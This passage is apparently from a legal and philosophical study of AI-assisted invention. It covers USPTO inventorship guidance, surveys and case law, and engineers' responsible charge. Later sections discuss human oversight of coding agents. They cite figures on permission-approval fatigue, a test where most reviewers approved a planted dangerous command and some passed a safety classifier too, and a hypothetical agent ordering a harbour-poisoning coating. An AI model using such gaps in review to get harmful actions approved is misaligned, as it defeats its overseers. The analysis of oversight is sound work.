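The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) extended the Pannu factors, the test for joint inventors, to a person working alone with AI. The office accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor. Since only humans can be inventors, it told examiners to apply the three factors to the person's contribution. At least one person had to have contributed significantly to each claim, and applicants had to amend or cancel any claim that did not meet this requirement.

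The office admitted that there was no clear line, and offered five principles:

1. Using AI does not stop a person from being an inventor.
2. Someone who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor of what it produces. But the way a person constructs a prompt, to draw out a particular solution to a specific problem, could be a significant contribution.
3. Building or testing the AI's answer is not enough by itself, and recognising its value may not be either, particularly if that value would be apparent to anyone in the field. Someone who makes a significant contribution to the answer may be an inventor. So may someone whose successful experiment completes the conception.
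4. A person who develops an essential building block of the invention may be an inventor without taking part in every later step. This can include somebody who designs, builds or trains an AI system with a specific problem in view.
5. Owning or overseeing an AI system does not by itself make anyone an inventor.

The office relied on *In re VerHoef* (2018), a case about a dog harness, for its position on owners and overseers. VerHoef had recognised the problem of connecting the harness's cord to the dog's toes, but somebody else proposed how to do it. The Federal Circuit refused to treat VerHoef as the sole inventor and declined to endorse the idea that "intellectual domination" of a project determines inventorship. A manager who merely approves an agent's steps contributes less than VerHoef, who at least identified the problem.

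It is harder to say when a prompt would be enough. Someone who names a repellent compound and asks the agent for the proportions has supplied part of the solution, and the prompt only conveys it. But the office's wording could also cover someone with no chemical ideas who is very good at getting useful answers out of AI. That person has a real skill, but it is skill in searching. Freeman used an automated search tool called BLAST to find genetic sequences, and the USPTO noted that his claim to be an inventor also rested on his later experiments, in which he found PD-L1 in several types of tumour.

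The people who advised the office disagreed about whether AI could do the inventive part. The American Intellectual Property Law Association wrote that AI's contributions would not amount to joint inventorship even if a human had made them, because people still make the core decisions. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, wrote that AI was becoming capable of patentable contributions when a human had only directed it to a problem. If the association was right, the guidance was largely unnecessary, because the human would nearly always be the inventor.

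### Why the office changed its mind

The USPTO withdrew this guidance in November 2025 on the ground that a machine cannot be a joint inventor, and returned to the ordinary test of conception for a person working alone. That choice of test is hard to fault, because *Pannu* interpreted a section of the Patent Act about people who invent together, and in 2024 the office had cited no case that extended the *Pannu* factors to a person working alone. But the change does not settle how much of a solution the human must supply when a machine supplies the rest, and a machine can supply most of a solution whether or not the law calls it an inventor.

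Suppose that B works alone and the company claims the exact formula that the agent found. Under the 2024 guidance, B had a decent argument that binding a repellent to silicone was a significant part of the solution, and it did not matter that the agent chose the compound. Under the 2025 guidance, B must have known every feature of the claim, and B did not know them when typing the prompt. B can pass only if knowledge gained from the agent's report counts as conception. But if it counts for B, it also counts for A, who typed only the goal and then read the same report. Without the Pannu factors, a person working alone now needs to contribute either the whole solution or hardly any of it, depending on how courts treat knowledge gained from the report.

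The number of humans also matters. When two people work with an agent, the office still uses the Pannu factors to decide whether each is a joint inventor. B might therefore need to make only a significant contribution when working with a colleague, but to conceive the complete idea when working alone. It would be strange if adding a colleague strengthened B's case for inventorship. A court could avoid this by requiring the joint inventors to have conceived every claimed feature between them. The Federal Circuit said something close to this in *Ethicon*, where it held that the conceived invention must include every claimed feature but that each inventor need perform only part of the task. Under that rule, a patent claim would fail if its key feature came from the agent, however many people had worked on the rest.

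### A survey of 23 people

Because there were almost no court decisions to study, *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) surveyed 23 people, including students of intellectual property, professors, patent attorneys and AI experts. Eleven of them had professional experience with patents. They answered between 19 and 31 August 2024, while the Pannu guidance was in force. Respondents said whether they agreed that the human researcher in each of six hypothetical inventions met the legal criteria for an inventor. The cases came in pairs, and the second in each pair added a human step.

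| Case | What the human did | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Folding bicycle | Asked ChatGPT for patent claims to a bicycle that folds as compactly as possible | 17% (4 people) | 13% (3) | 70% (16) |
| 2. Folding bicycle, revised | Also told it to use a single frame with a folding fork and folding rear stays | 30% (7) | 35% (8) | 35% (8) |
| 3. Air disinfection device | Chose which features of an existing device an AI simulation should vary, and over what range | 65% (15) | 22% (5) | 13% (3) |
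| 4. Air disinfection device, revised | Also noticed that the device would work nearly as well with one fan instead of two | 65% (15) | 22% (5) | 13% (3) |
| 5. Touchscreen gestures | Asked ChatGPT to improve on an Apple patent without infringing it | 35% (8) | 22% (5) | 43% (10) |
| 6. Touchscreen gestures, revised | Also asked it to loosen some of the wording | 43% (10) | 17% (4) | 39% (9) |

The comments are more informative than the percentages. One patent expert thought the researcher in the air disinfection example had come up with the alternatives, such as a honeycomb filter, and the AI had only calculated which worked best. Another compared the AI to laboratory technicians who carry out experiments someone else devised.

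In the second bicycle case, the experts disagreed about the size of the user's contribution relative to the whole invention, which is the second Pannu factor. One thought the user had now solved the technical problem and ChatGPT had merely added obvious details. Another thought the user had provided only a slight specification and ChatGPT had added new features that nobody had asked for. An objection to the touchscreen revision was that the human had changed how the invention was claimed without adding anything to the invention.

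One respondent made the best case for the approach that the USPTO later abandoned. The respondent argued that if a lead engineer gave an air disinfection problem to a research team, she and her team would all be co-inventors, and that replacing the team with an AI system would not change what she did.

A survey of 23 people cannot establish what patent experts in general think. Even if they had been chosen at random, a figure of 65% could easily be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. The number of people who agreed differed by only two between the two touchscreen cases. The questionnaire did not specify which country's law to apply, and presenting the cases in pairs may have encouraged people to treat the extra step as important. The drop from sixteen to eight in the number who rejected the bicycle's inventor is somewhat better evidence, because the same people answered both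 times. At most, the results suggest that people who know the field see a difference between giving a machine options to test and asking it to suggest them.

Shchetynin and colleagues propose a much larger experiment, in which companies, universities or individuals would file real patent applications with different amounts of human input and appeal any refusals. The aim is to find out how much human input patent offices and courts require. One version of the plan assumes that inventions can be ranked on a single scale, from no human contribution to only human contribution. Their own results give some reason to doubt this assumption, because respondents seem to have cared at least as much about the kind of human contribution as about the amount.

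They also describe an application that Henry Perritt has already filed. In November 2024 he asked ChatGPT to design a system for finding products that infringe a patent, drafted the application with its help, and gave the USPTO a declaration explaining how he had used it. In March 2025 the office rejected the application as obvious and as ineligible subject matter, but did not object to Perritt as the inventor. Shchetynin and colleagues suggest that his contribution may have been sufficient, or that the office may already have been reconsidering its guidance after a change of government policy in January. Another possible explanation is that the examiner already had two good grounds for refusal and little reason to look for a third.

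### Proving who thought of what

Wherever the threshold is, an omitted co-inventor must prove which ideas they contributed. In *Ethicon*, the Federal Circuit explained that this requires "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, and that the person's own testimony is not enough unless other evidence corroborates it. Documents from the time often provide that corroboration, and another witness or the circumstances of the work may also do so. Judges consider all the evidence together.

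One of Choi's sketches showed a probe running inside the shaft and out through an opening near the end of the blade. Yoon did not dispute that Choi had drawn the sketches, but said they illustrated what he had told Choi. The sketches alone could not refute this. However, Yoon had altered and backdated documents, and had testified that he was working with Choi in 1975, five years before they met. In the lens case, Link's memo of the 1980 meeting, which was the manufacturer's own record, counted against him. He wrote three paragraphs about the licence and his plans to follow it up, and one sentence about one-piece construction, which he compared to a lens the company was already making.

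A log of prompts can help corroborate a user's claim to have contributed an idea, as the sketches did for Choi. If the user names a compound on Monday and the agent calculates the proportions on Tuesday, the log shows the order of events. But like the sketches, it doesn't show where an idea came from. It shows who typed the idea, but that person might have got it from a colleague or another AI system whose log nobody kept. Laboratory notebooks, emails and co-workers' testimony can help establish the source, especially notebooks and emails that predate the first prompt.

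Applicants have a duty to disclose information that is material to patentability. In 2024 guidance, the USPTO said this could include evidence that a named inventor's supposed contribution came from an AI system, though it expected that applicants would rarely need to submit information about inventorship. The duty existed before that guidance and still applies now that the guidance is no longer in effect.

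An omitted human inventor can demand to be named, but an AI system cannot, as Shchetynin and colleagues point out, so one of the usual checks on a false list of inventors is missing. The most likely challenger is a competitor being sued for infringement, as Iolab and U.S. Surgical were, and its lawyers would ask for the logs.

### Can anyone separate the contributions?

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that even perfect logs would not be enough to trace who contributed what, because the contributions of person and agent become entangled. An agent's steps are partly random, it responds to the whole history of an exchange, and it adapts to its user's preferences without being told to. Suppose a scholar's earlier prompts emphasised comparative constitutional law, and the agent now adds foreign court decisions to its research unasked. The idea could be the agent's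 own or could come from the scholar's prompts. A log would contain the prompts and the addition, but not the process that led from one to the other, and each round of revision can obscure the previous one. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that a rule based on tracing origins either fails or requires a test of whether contributions are separable, which nobody could apply to ordinary work.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a principle called functional equivalence. When reasonable record-keeping cannot establish who contributed what, the law would treat human and AI contributions as equivalent when allocating rights and responsibility. The rights would go to a human, so the principle does not imply that machines have rights or that their work has the same moral worth. In patent law, the inventor would be the person who orchestrated the AI-assisted work, validated the result and reduced it to practice,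 even if the AI had the decisive idea. The inventor would have to disclose the AI's part to the patent office and explain how to replicate the invention. Mukherjee and Chang accept that Congress would have to change the law.

Their argument about entanglement proves less than they need. Conception depends on what a person had in mind, and finding that out does not require knowing how the agent works internally. If a chemist had never thought of a compound before the agent named it, she did not conceive it, even if her earlier prompts had helped lead the agent to it. Human colleagues also influence each other in ways that nobody can reconstruct. Courts handle this by going through the claims feature by feature and asking who proposed what. If the evidence is insufficient, they rule against the party with the burden of proof.

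The argument is stronger for long exchanges in which a person keeps reacting to an agent's drafts. After a few hundred rounds, an important feature may have developed from a vague remark by the person and a partly correct suggestion from the agent. Ruling against the side with the burden of proof would then decide the case without establishing what happened. Some default rule may be necessary for such cases, and Mukherjee and Chang's rule at least requires a person to do something.

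However, their patent rule goes beyond the problem meant to justify it. A default makes sense when nobody can tell whose idea it was, but they would also credit the human when everyone knows that the decisive idea came from the AI. The real reason for doing so would be to give people an incentive to bring inventions to the public. The rule also needs a definition of "orchestrated". If typing a goal is enough, A could become an inventor by checking the result and paying a laboratory to make the coating. If it isn't, courts must still decide how much direction a person must give. A default for unclear cases may also reward people for keeping unclear records, though the requirement of reasonable record-keeping would limit this.

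Mukherjee and Chang concede that the capabilities their argument depends on are still developing. They recommend collecting large numbers of logs and using statistics to estimate how much of a result the human's prompts explain. One candidate is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint product among its contributors. They expect this to give courts rough evidence rather than a perfect record. Yet elsewhere they reject proportional shares, arguing that nobody can observe the relative contributions. If the statistics were good enough for a court, the contributions would be easier to separate than Mukherjee and Chang claim.

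### The people who built the model

The developers of a general-purpose AI model contribute something to everything its users make with it. Their company cannot be an inventor, but its engineers are human and could in principle be joint inventors with a user. Under the 2024 guidance, someone who designed, built or trained an AI system in view of a specific problem could qualify as an inventor. That guidance is no longer in force, but the *Dana-Farber* ruling it relied on still stands, and the Pannu factors still apply when the developer and the user are both human.

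Engineers who build a general-purpose model are unlikely to qualify as joint inventors. Freeman and Wood discovered particular facts about tumours and the immune system on which the treatments relied. Engineers who have never thought about ship hulls have supplied only a general way of finding answers. They also haven't collaborated with the user. The law firm Finnegan quotes *Eli Lilly v. Aradigm* (2004), in which the Federal Circuit required joint inventors to have "some open line of communication" during or close to the time of their inventive efforts. A microscope maker doesn't collaborate with every biologist who buys its product, and selling access to a model hardly meets the requirement either.

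A developer who works directly with the shipping company is a better candidate. Suppose she finds that one family of compounds repels barnacles unusually well, and restricts the agent's search to that family. She has then contributed part of the solution while in contact with the company. If she only gathers data on marine coatings and improves the model's predictions, her claim is much weaker, because she has built a better tool. The 2024 guidance might have covered her if she had trained the model "to elicit a particular solution", but it is hard to see how she could do that without already having some idea of the solution.

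### Verdicts on the hull coating

- A supplied a goal and no part of the solution, so A is not an inventor, alone or jointly.
- B could be a joint inventor if a human chemist had completed the formula, unless binding repellents to silicone was already common knowledge. B alone with an agent had a reasonable claim to the exact formula under the 2024 guidance, and has a doubtful one now.
- C is an inventor of the altered composition if the change matters to how the coating works and C had the rest of the formula in mind. Testing panels is not enough, except in the unusual case where nobody could have conceived the coating before a test succeeded. If B and C worked together, both may pass the Pannu factors, but neither of them chose the compound.
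- D oversaw the agent and contributed nothing to the coating, so D is not an inventor.
- E contributed nothing and fails all three factors.

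## Supervision: when another's work counts as one's own

Inventors often send samples to outside laboratories, hire technicians and ask colleagues to run tests. Under a rule called inurement, US patent law often treats the results as if the inventor had obtained them. A person who hands work to an AI agent might hope for the same treatment. Courts have set out what an inventor must do to qualify, and supervision matters surprisingly little.

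### A result nobody had asked for

In the early 1980s two biotechnology companies, Genentech and Chiron, wanted to make baker's yeast produce IGF-I, a human protein that promotes growth, and both applied for patents on the DNA that would do this. Under the rules of the time, Genentech could win only by showing that it had reduced the invention to practice before Chiron's filing date. It had built the DNA, but its yeast produced IGF-I with an extra piece attached. Somebody therefore had to recognise before that date that the altered protein would still promote growth.

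Genentech had sent the protein to a Dr Hintz, who tested whether it would bind to the same receptors as IGF-I. It did, and Hintz concluded that enough of it would make an animal grow. He did not pass this conclusion on to the inventors, who heard only that the test was positive and took this to mean that the sample contained something like IGF-I. A trial judge ruled for Genentech, reasoning that Hintz was working as the company's agent and his understanding therefore counted for the inventors.

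The Federal Circuit's *Genentech v. Chiron* (2000) reversed that ruling. The judges held that another person's recognition that an invention works can count for the inventor only if at least three conditions hold:

1. The inventor had conceived the invention.
2. The inventor expected the thing tested to work for the invention's purpose.
3. The inventor submitted it for testing for that purpose.

Genentech's inventors had asked Hintz whether the yeast was making an IGF-I-like substance, not whether the substance promoted growth. His insight about growth therefore did not count as theirs, even though he was the company's agent.

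The judges drew these conditions from two decisions by the patent office's appeal board. In one, *D'Silva v. Drabek* (1981), an inventor expected his compound to kill insects and gave it to his company's testing group. The board held that the group's work counted for him "whether he knew about it or not", so D'Silva could take credit for a result he had never seen. Genentech's inventors got no credit for a discovery about their own sample because, unlike D'Silva, they had not asked the right question.

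### The artery graft

A long dispute over artificial arteries shows how finely courts distinguish between parts of another person's work. Peter Cooper managed an Arizona factory where W.L. Gore, the maker of Gore-Tex, made tubes of stretched Teflon. Surgeons hoped to use the tubes to replace blood vessels. In the stretched material, thin fibres called fibrils connect solid lumps. Their length turned out to be critical, because short fibrils keep tissue from growing into the wall of the tube and long ones let blood leak out.

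Between February and April 1973 Cooper sent tubes to David Goldfarb, a surgeon at the Arizona Heart Institute, who used them for 21 grafts in dogs. The patent office's board found that Cooper had conceived the invention, including the right range of fibril lengths, by 5 June. On 13 June one of Goldfarb's grafts proved successful, and in July he measured its fibrils. Both men applied for patents. In *Cooper v. Goldfarb* (1998), the Federal Circuit agreed with the board that Goldfarb was the first to reduce the invention to practice, but told the board to consider whether Goldfarb's work counted for Cooper.

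When the case came back, the Federal Circuit applied the three conditions separately to the two things Goldfarb had learned (*Cooper v. Goldfarb*, 2001).

| | The tube worked as a graft | Its fibrils were the right length |
|---|---|---|
| Had Cooper conceived this before Goldfarb's result? | Yes | Yes |
| Did he expect it of the tube he sent? | Yes. His covering letter called the material the latest attempt at a satisfactory graft for small arteries | No. He was thinking about how porous the material was |
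| Did he ask Goldfarb to test it? | Yes. He sent the tube for use as a graft | No. He never mentioned fibril length |
| Did Goldfarb's finding count for him? | Yes | No |

Cooper needed both findings, so Goldfarb won. Measurements in 1984 confirmed that the fibrils had been the right length all along, but the judges would not let Cooper use those measurements to prove what he had known in 1973.

The board had held it against Cooper that he did not yet have the idea when he sent the tube. The Federal Circuit corrected this, holding that the idea may come after the request as long as it comes before the other person's result. The board had also given weight to Cooper's lack of authority over Goldfarb, but Cooper did not need it. The court credited him with the success of the graft even though Goldfarb was free to run his experiments as he liked or to ignore Cooper's tubes altogether.

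Gore later argued, also unsuccessfully, that Cooper was at least a joint inventor of Goldfarb's graft. The court cited Cooper's "utter lack of understanding of what would make a successful graft", as quoted by the law firm Finnegan (2012). Cooper had supplied the tube that worked but had never told Goldfarb which of its properties mattered.

The NIH tests of AZT fit the same pattern, because Burroughs Wellcome had written down its idea before the tests and asked for a test against HIV. The Federal Circuit held that the results counted for the company even though its scientist "hardly controlled the conduct of the testing".

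The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (1995) defended that ruling, although NIH had by then decided that its own scientists were joint inventors. The brief relied partly on *Applegate v. Scherer* (1964), in which a federal agency was screening chemicals for one that would control sea lampreys. A chemical company suggested a compound and sent a sample. The agency tested it, found that it worked, and claimed to be the sole inventor. The court sided with the company, which had named the compound and its use before the test.

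### Goulding and the blacksmith

Hintz, Goldfarb and the lamprey agency all tested something they had received. Helpers also improve what they are given, and the leading case on that is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agawam Company v. Jordan*, from December 1868. John Goulding, a machinist in Massachusetts, had worked for years on the series of machines that turned raw wool into yarn. The old process produced short rolls of wool, which children spliced together by hand on a machine called a billy. Goulding wanted to produce one continuous roll and eliminate the billy.

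In 1824, when Goulding had nearly finished his machine, he asked Edward Winslow, a blacksmith in his service, what he thought of some devices at a neighbour's factory. Winslow said the principle was good but the means were bad, and suggested a spool and drum instead. "You don't know anything," Goulding replied, if the witnesses remembered correctly. When a trial at his mill seemed to succeed, Goulding offered Winslow $2,500 and half the proceeds. Then the trial broke down, and Goulding said the plan wasn't worth a cent. He later got it to work by adding a part that wound the wool evenly, and built the result into his machine. In 1826 he received a patent on the whole combination.

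Some forty years later, the patent's owner sued the Agawam company, which argued that Winslow was the real inventor. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because Winslow had contributed only two useful parts to a much larger machine. When an employer has conceived the plan of an invention and is experimenting to perfect it, the Court said, employees' discoveries along the way generally belong to the employer if they are "ancillary to the plan and preconceived design". To count as the inventor, an employee must supply the substance of the whole invention, in enough detail for an ordinary mechanic to build it without ingenuity.

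The ruling is weaker authority against Winslow than it looks, because the company had argued that he invented everything and the judges never decided whether he was a joint inventor. One of Goulding's claims required bobbins resting on revolving drums. A modern court would have to ask whether Winslow's suggestion was a significant part of that claim, as Choi's hole in the blade was in the trocar case, and might well put his name on the patent. But the court would first have to believe the story, and forty people swore that the main witness for Winslow had a bad reputation for truthfulness.

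### When the agent supplies the idea

In each of these cases the winning inventor had an idea before the helper's result arrived. The same reasoning applies fairly easily when the helper is an AI agent. If a chemist settles on a formula and has an agent run the seawater tests through a robotic laboratory, the chemist's claim to the formula is as strong as if a technician had run them.

When the agent finds the formula, a person who typed only a goal cannot claim it through inurement, which attaches a helper's work to an idea the inventor already has. Under *Agawam*, a worker who handed his employer a complete new machine would have been its inventor. An agent that does the same cannot be an inventor under US law, but that doesn't strengthen the employer's claim, because the patent of Goulding, the employer in *Agawam*, rested on his own plan.

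One could reply that *Agawam* was partly about fairness between two people. The judges said that "common justice" would not let a helper who gave partial aid take the whole result of the originator's work, and they also protected employees who made inventions of their own. An agent has no credit to lose, so perhaps courts should be more willing to credit the person with whatever it discovers. This is a decent argument for additions to an existing plan, but it doesn't help A, who had no plan. B, who told the agent to bind a repellent compound to a silicone base, could call the agent's choice of compound ancillary to that plan. But the compound may be what makes the coating patentable, in which case the agent contributed more than the helper in *Agawam*, who supplied a spool and drum.

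Unread results raise another difficulty. Hintz understood what his test meant, and the dispute was over who could benefit from his understanding. If an agent is laboratory equipment, as the USPTO maintains, nobody has understood a successful test until a person reads the log. Treating the agent as equipment keeps it from being a rival inventor, but may also prevent its user from relying on the rule that helped D'Silva. This difficulty will seldom decide a case, because filing dates now settle most contests over who was first.

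### The engineer's seal

Patent law lets an inventor with a complete idea leave the rest to others, but an engineer who did that could lose their licence. In the United States, a licensed engineer may put their seal on the plans for a building or bridge only after being in "responsible charge" of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), quotes the definition in a model law that NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, wrote for the states: "the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". The engineer must be actively engaged "from conception to completion", and must either make the engineering decisions or direct and control the people who make them. An engineer who first sees the drawings when they are finished does not meet this standard, even after checking them carefully.

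States word the rule differently. The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility to the definition. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*, it is enough that the engineer "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions, which leaves more room for other people's ideas. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) explained that its revised rule no longer mentions employees, so the engineer need not employ the people who do the drafting, though the engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work. Training slides from the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026), add that the engineer must have the power to change or reject the work throughout its development and be able to answer questions about the decisions.

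Engineers call the corresponding offence plan stamping, which means sealing plans that someone else prepared without the engineer's supervision. This is prohibited even if the plans are sound, because the public relies on the seal as a sign that a qualified person controlled the work. *New Jersey PE Disciplinary Actions*, by the engineer-training company PDH-Pro, reviewed eleven recent cases in the state and found failure to provide responsible charge among the violations.

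The best-known disciplinary case over a seal followed the collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, which killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had replaced long hanging rods with pairs of shorter ones, so the upper walkway also had to carry the lower one. Jack Gillum had sealed the structural drawings but left the project to Daniel Duncan, another engineer at his firm. Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences, and the state's Court of Appeals upheld this in 1988. Gillum objected to being disciplined for work he had delegated, but the court held that he had accepted responsibility for the plans by sealing them.

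Gillum's own firm had done the design, so he was not a plan stamper in the usual sense. But his case shows why an engineer gains nothing by saying that he never looked at the work. The engineer answers for its mistakes whether or not he supervised it, and if he didn't, he was also wrong to use the seal.

Licensing boards now apply these rules to AI. In July 2025 the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved guidelines that hold engineers fully responsible however much the AI contributed. Engineers are also told to keep records of inputs, methods and checks to support their claim to have been in responsible charge. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors calls AI a tool that engineers should not rely on "without oversight and review". *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, issued by the Idaho Board of Licensure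 of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors in January 2026, recommends NCEES's statement on AI to licensees, though Idaho has not made that statement law. An engineer who lets an agent design a footbridge and then checks the finished drawings line by line has given them the review that Texas asks for, but it is much more doubtful that the engineer exercised direct control from conception to completion.

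Inventors and engineers thus face almost opposite demands, and the difference makes sense. A patent rewards someone for an idea, so an inventor must have the idea but need not watch the work. An engineer's seal protects the people who will walk across a bridge, so the engineer has to stay involved while others develop the ideas, whoever had them.

### What people do when an agent asks permission

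Most of the public evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve each action, but users can let it approve its own actions instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

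Anthropic takes this to mean that beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users supervise better. Neither figure measures whether anyone read the work. People who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, and people unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

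The reasons for interrupting are more informative. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements. Correcting the agent can be a real contribution to the result, but stopping it because it is slow is not. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

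People were less involved in harder work. Among the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Checking every step becomes impractical when there are thousands. Anthropic could not see what its customers did afterwards, so people may have thoroughly reviewed some of the remaining work.

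In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for many Claude Code users. A second AI system, a classifier, now checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason for the change that users had approved 97% of permission requests. This figure proves little by itself, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 out of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

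Planting a request that reviewers ought to refuse helps tell the careful ones from the careless ones. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 of the commands that the classifier let through, and the other 110 got past both.

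Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through that many requests may also have been the quickest to approve them from the start. The experiment is good evidence that people who approve one request after another miss obvious things. It is weaker evidence about people working on their own projects, because the testers were in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose. It also doesn't measure how well people can review, because nobody had told the testers to look for danger. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for approval don't make people safe, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Anthropic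 had an interest in the result because it was about to remove most of the requests.

Its comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of the harm.

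People behave differently when an agent shows them a plan before it starts. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. This suggests that many users read plans and have opinions about them. It does not show that they catch errors, because a user may reject a plan only out of a wish for something else. A person who rejects a plan and says what to do instead also contributes to the design, much as Goulding did, while someone who just approves one command after another adds nothing to it.

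### The tester and the approver

C tested forty of the agent's coatings and altered one. If C settled on the altered formula before having it tested to see whether it kept growth off the steel, the result counts for C, whoever or whatever ran the test. With the other thirty-nine, C is like the lamprey agency, which found out that somebody else's compound worked.

D had more authority over the agent than Cooper had over Goldfarb, but the agent's work didn't serve any idea of D's, so none of it counts as D's invention. An engineer who sealed drawings the way D approved requests would be stamping plans. In the second version, D could have stopped the coating from reaching the harbour by reading two requests, one for the order and one for the shipyard. Most of Anthropic's testers would probably have clicked through them too. That makes D's lapse ordinary, and a company that relies on someone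 to approve every step all day should expect it.

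## Control: shaping an outcome and being able to stop it

D could have kept the coating out of the harbour but had no influence on its ingredients. Whether that counts as control depends on whether the word means specifying the result, steering the work that produces it, or being able to stop that work. A person can have any one of these without the other two.

### Specifying, steering and stopping

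Specifying a result means deciding what it will be like. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), Andrien had told a printer in detail what to put on a map of a seaside community and had closely supervised the work. *Authors and Machines* (Ginsburg and Budiardjo, 2019), a study of authorship in copyright law, explains that the court compared the printer to a stenographer and held that Andrien was the author. If Andrien had instead mailed the same instructions and gone to sea for a month, he would still have specified the map, but he could not have steered or stopped the printer's work.

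Steering means deciding how the work proceeds. Ginsburg and Budiardjo imagine a photographer who positions a camera in the jungle, chooses the settings, starts a timer that takes pictures at intervals, and never comes back. Those choices shape every picture, but the photographer has not specified what the pictures will show (one animal eating another, for example) and can no longer stop the camera.

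A pilot can have the power to stop a manoeuvre without specifying or steering it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe aircraft systems that swerve automatically when another plane comes dangerously close. Pilots normally let the system act but can override it. A pilot who lets the swerve happen did not choose the manoeuvre or the new course, but could have prevented both.

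Rejecting work, even repeatedly, steers it only if the next version changes in response to the objection. Someone with only a veto can choose between the work as it stands and no work at all. In *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990), a producer claimed to be the author of a fifteen-second animated flight over Japan. He had supplied a map, had the right to approve the result, and had made suggestions, some of which the animator ignored. The court held that the animator was the author.

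A veto is also of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) points out that someone assigned to pause or stop a system may lack the information to judge whether it is making a mistake. D did not have that excuse, because the requests described what the agent was about to do.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many campaigners and policymakers agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed one in 2018. They thought that having a person "in the loop" was not enough, because that person might press a button by reflex whenever a light goes on, influence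 only the less important parts of the process, or misjudge what the machine can do.

They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which requires two things. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances a strong reason to act differently would lead to a different action. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors while somebody in the street needs help does not meet this condition, because he sees the reason to go out but can hardly act on it. Second, the process must be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and can't blame it afterwards, whereas someone who acts because of brainwashing has made no such choice.

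A person can have guidance control without the power to do anything else. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go another way, the instructor would have taken over and turned right. She guided the car through the turn even though she could not have prevented it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both parts of guidance control to such systems. They call the adapted parts tracking and tracing, and consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

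Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, a weapon tracks a commander's reason to spare children only if it would hold its fire when children are present. It must detect the relevant facts and adjust its behaviour to them. A system can produce good results without tracking the right reasons. One image classifier correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in its test photographs, but it relied on snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

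The same test applies to the agent that ordered the hull coating. If it would have gone ahead even with clear evidence that the repellent would poison the harbour, it was not tracking anyone's reason to keep the water clean, and it would have failed the test even if the compound had turned out to be harmless.

Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The standard example in moral philosophy is the drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink.

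The same person has to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though everyone means well and someone knows each relevant fact.

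People can control a system without watching it act. A commander who understands a weapon and uses it only where it will behave as intended could in principle keep control without approving each attack. Designers can also make tracking easier by changing the system's surroundings. An autonomous car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane. Similarly, the shipping company could have improved its control by taking away the agent's purchasing account.

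### Whose reasons?

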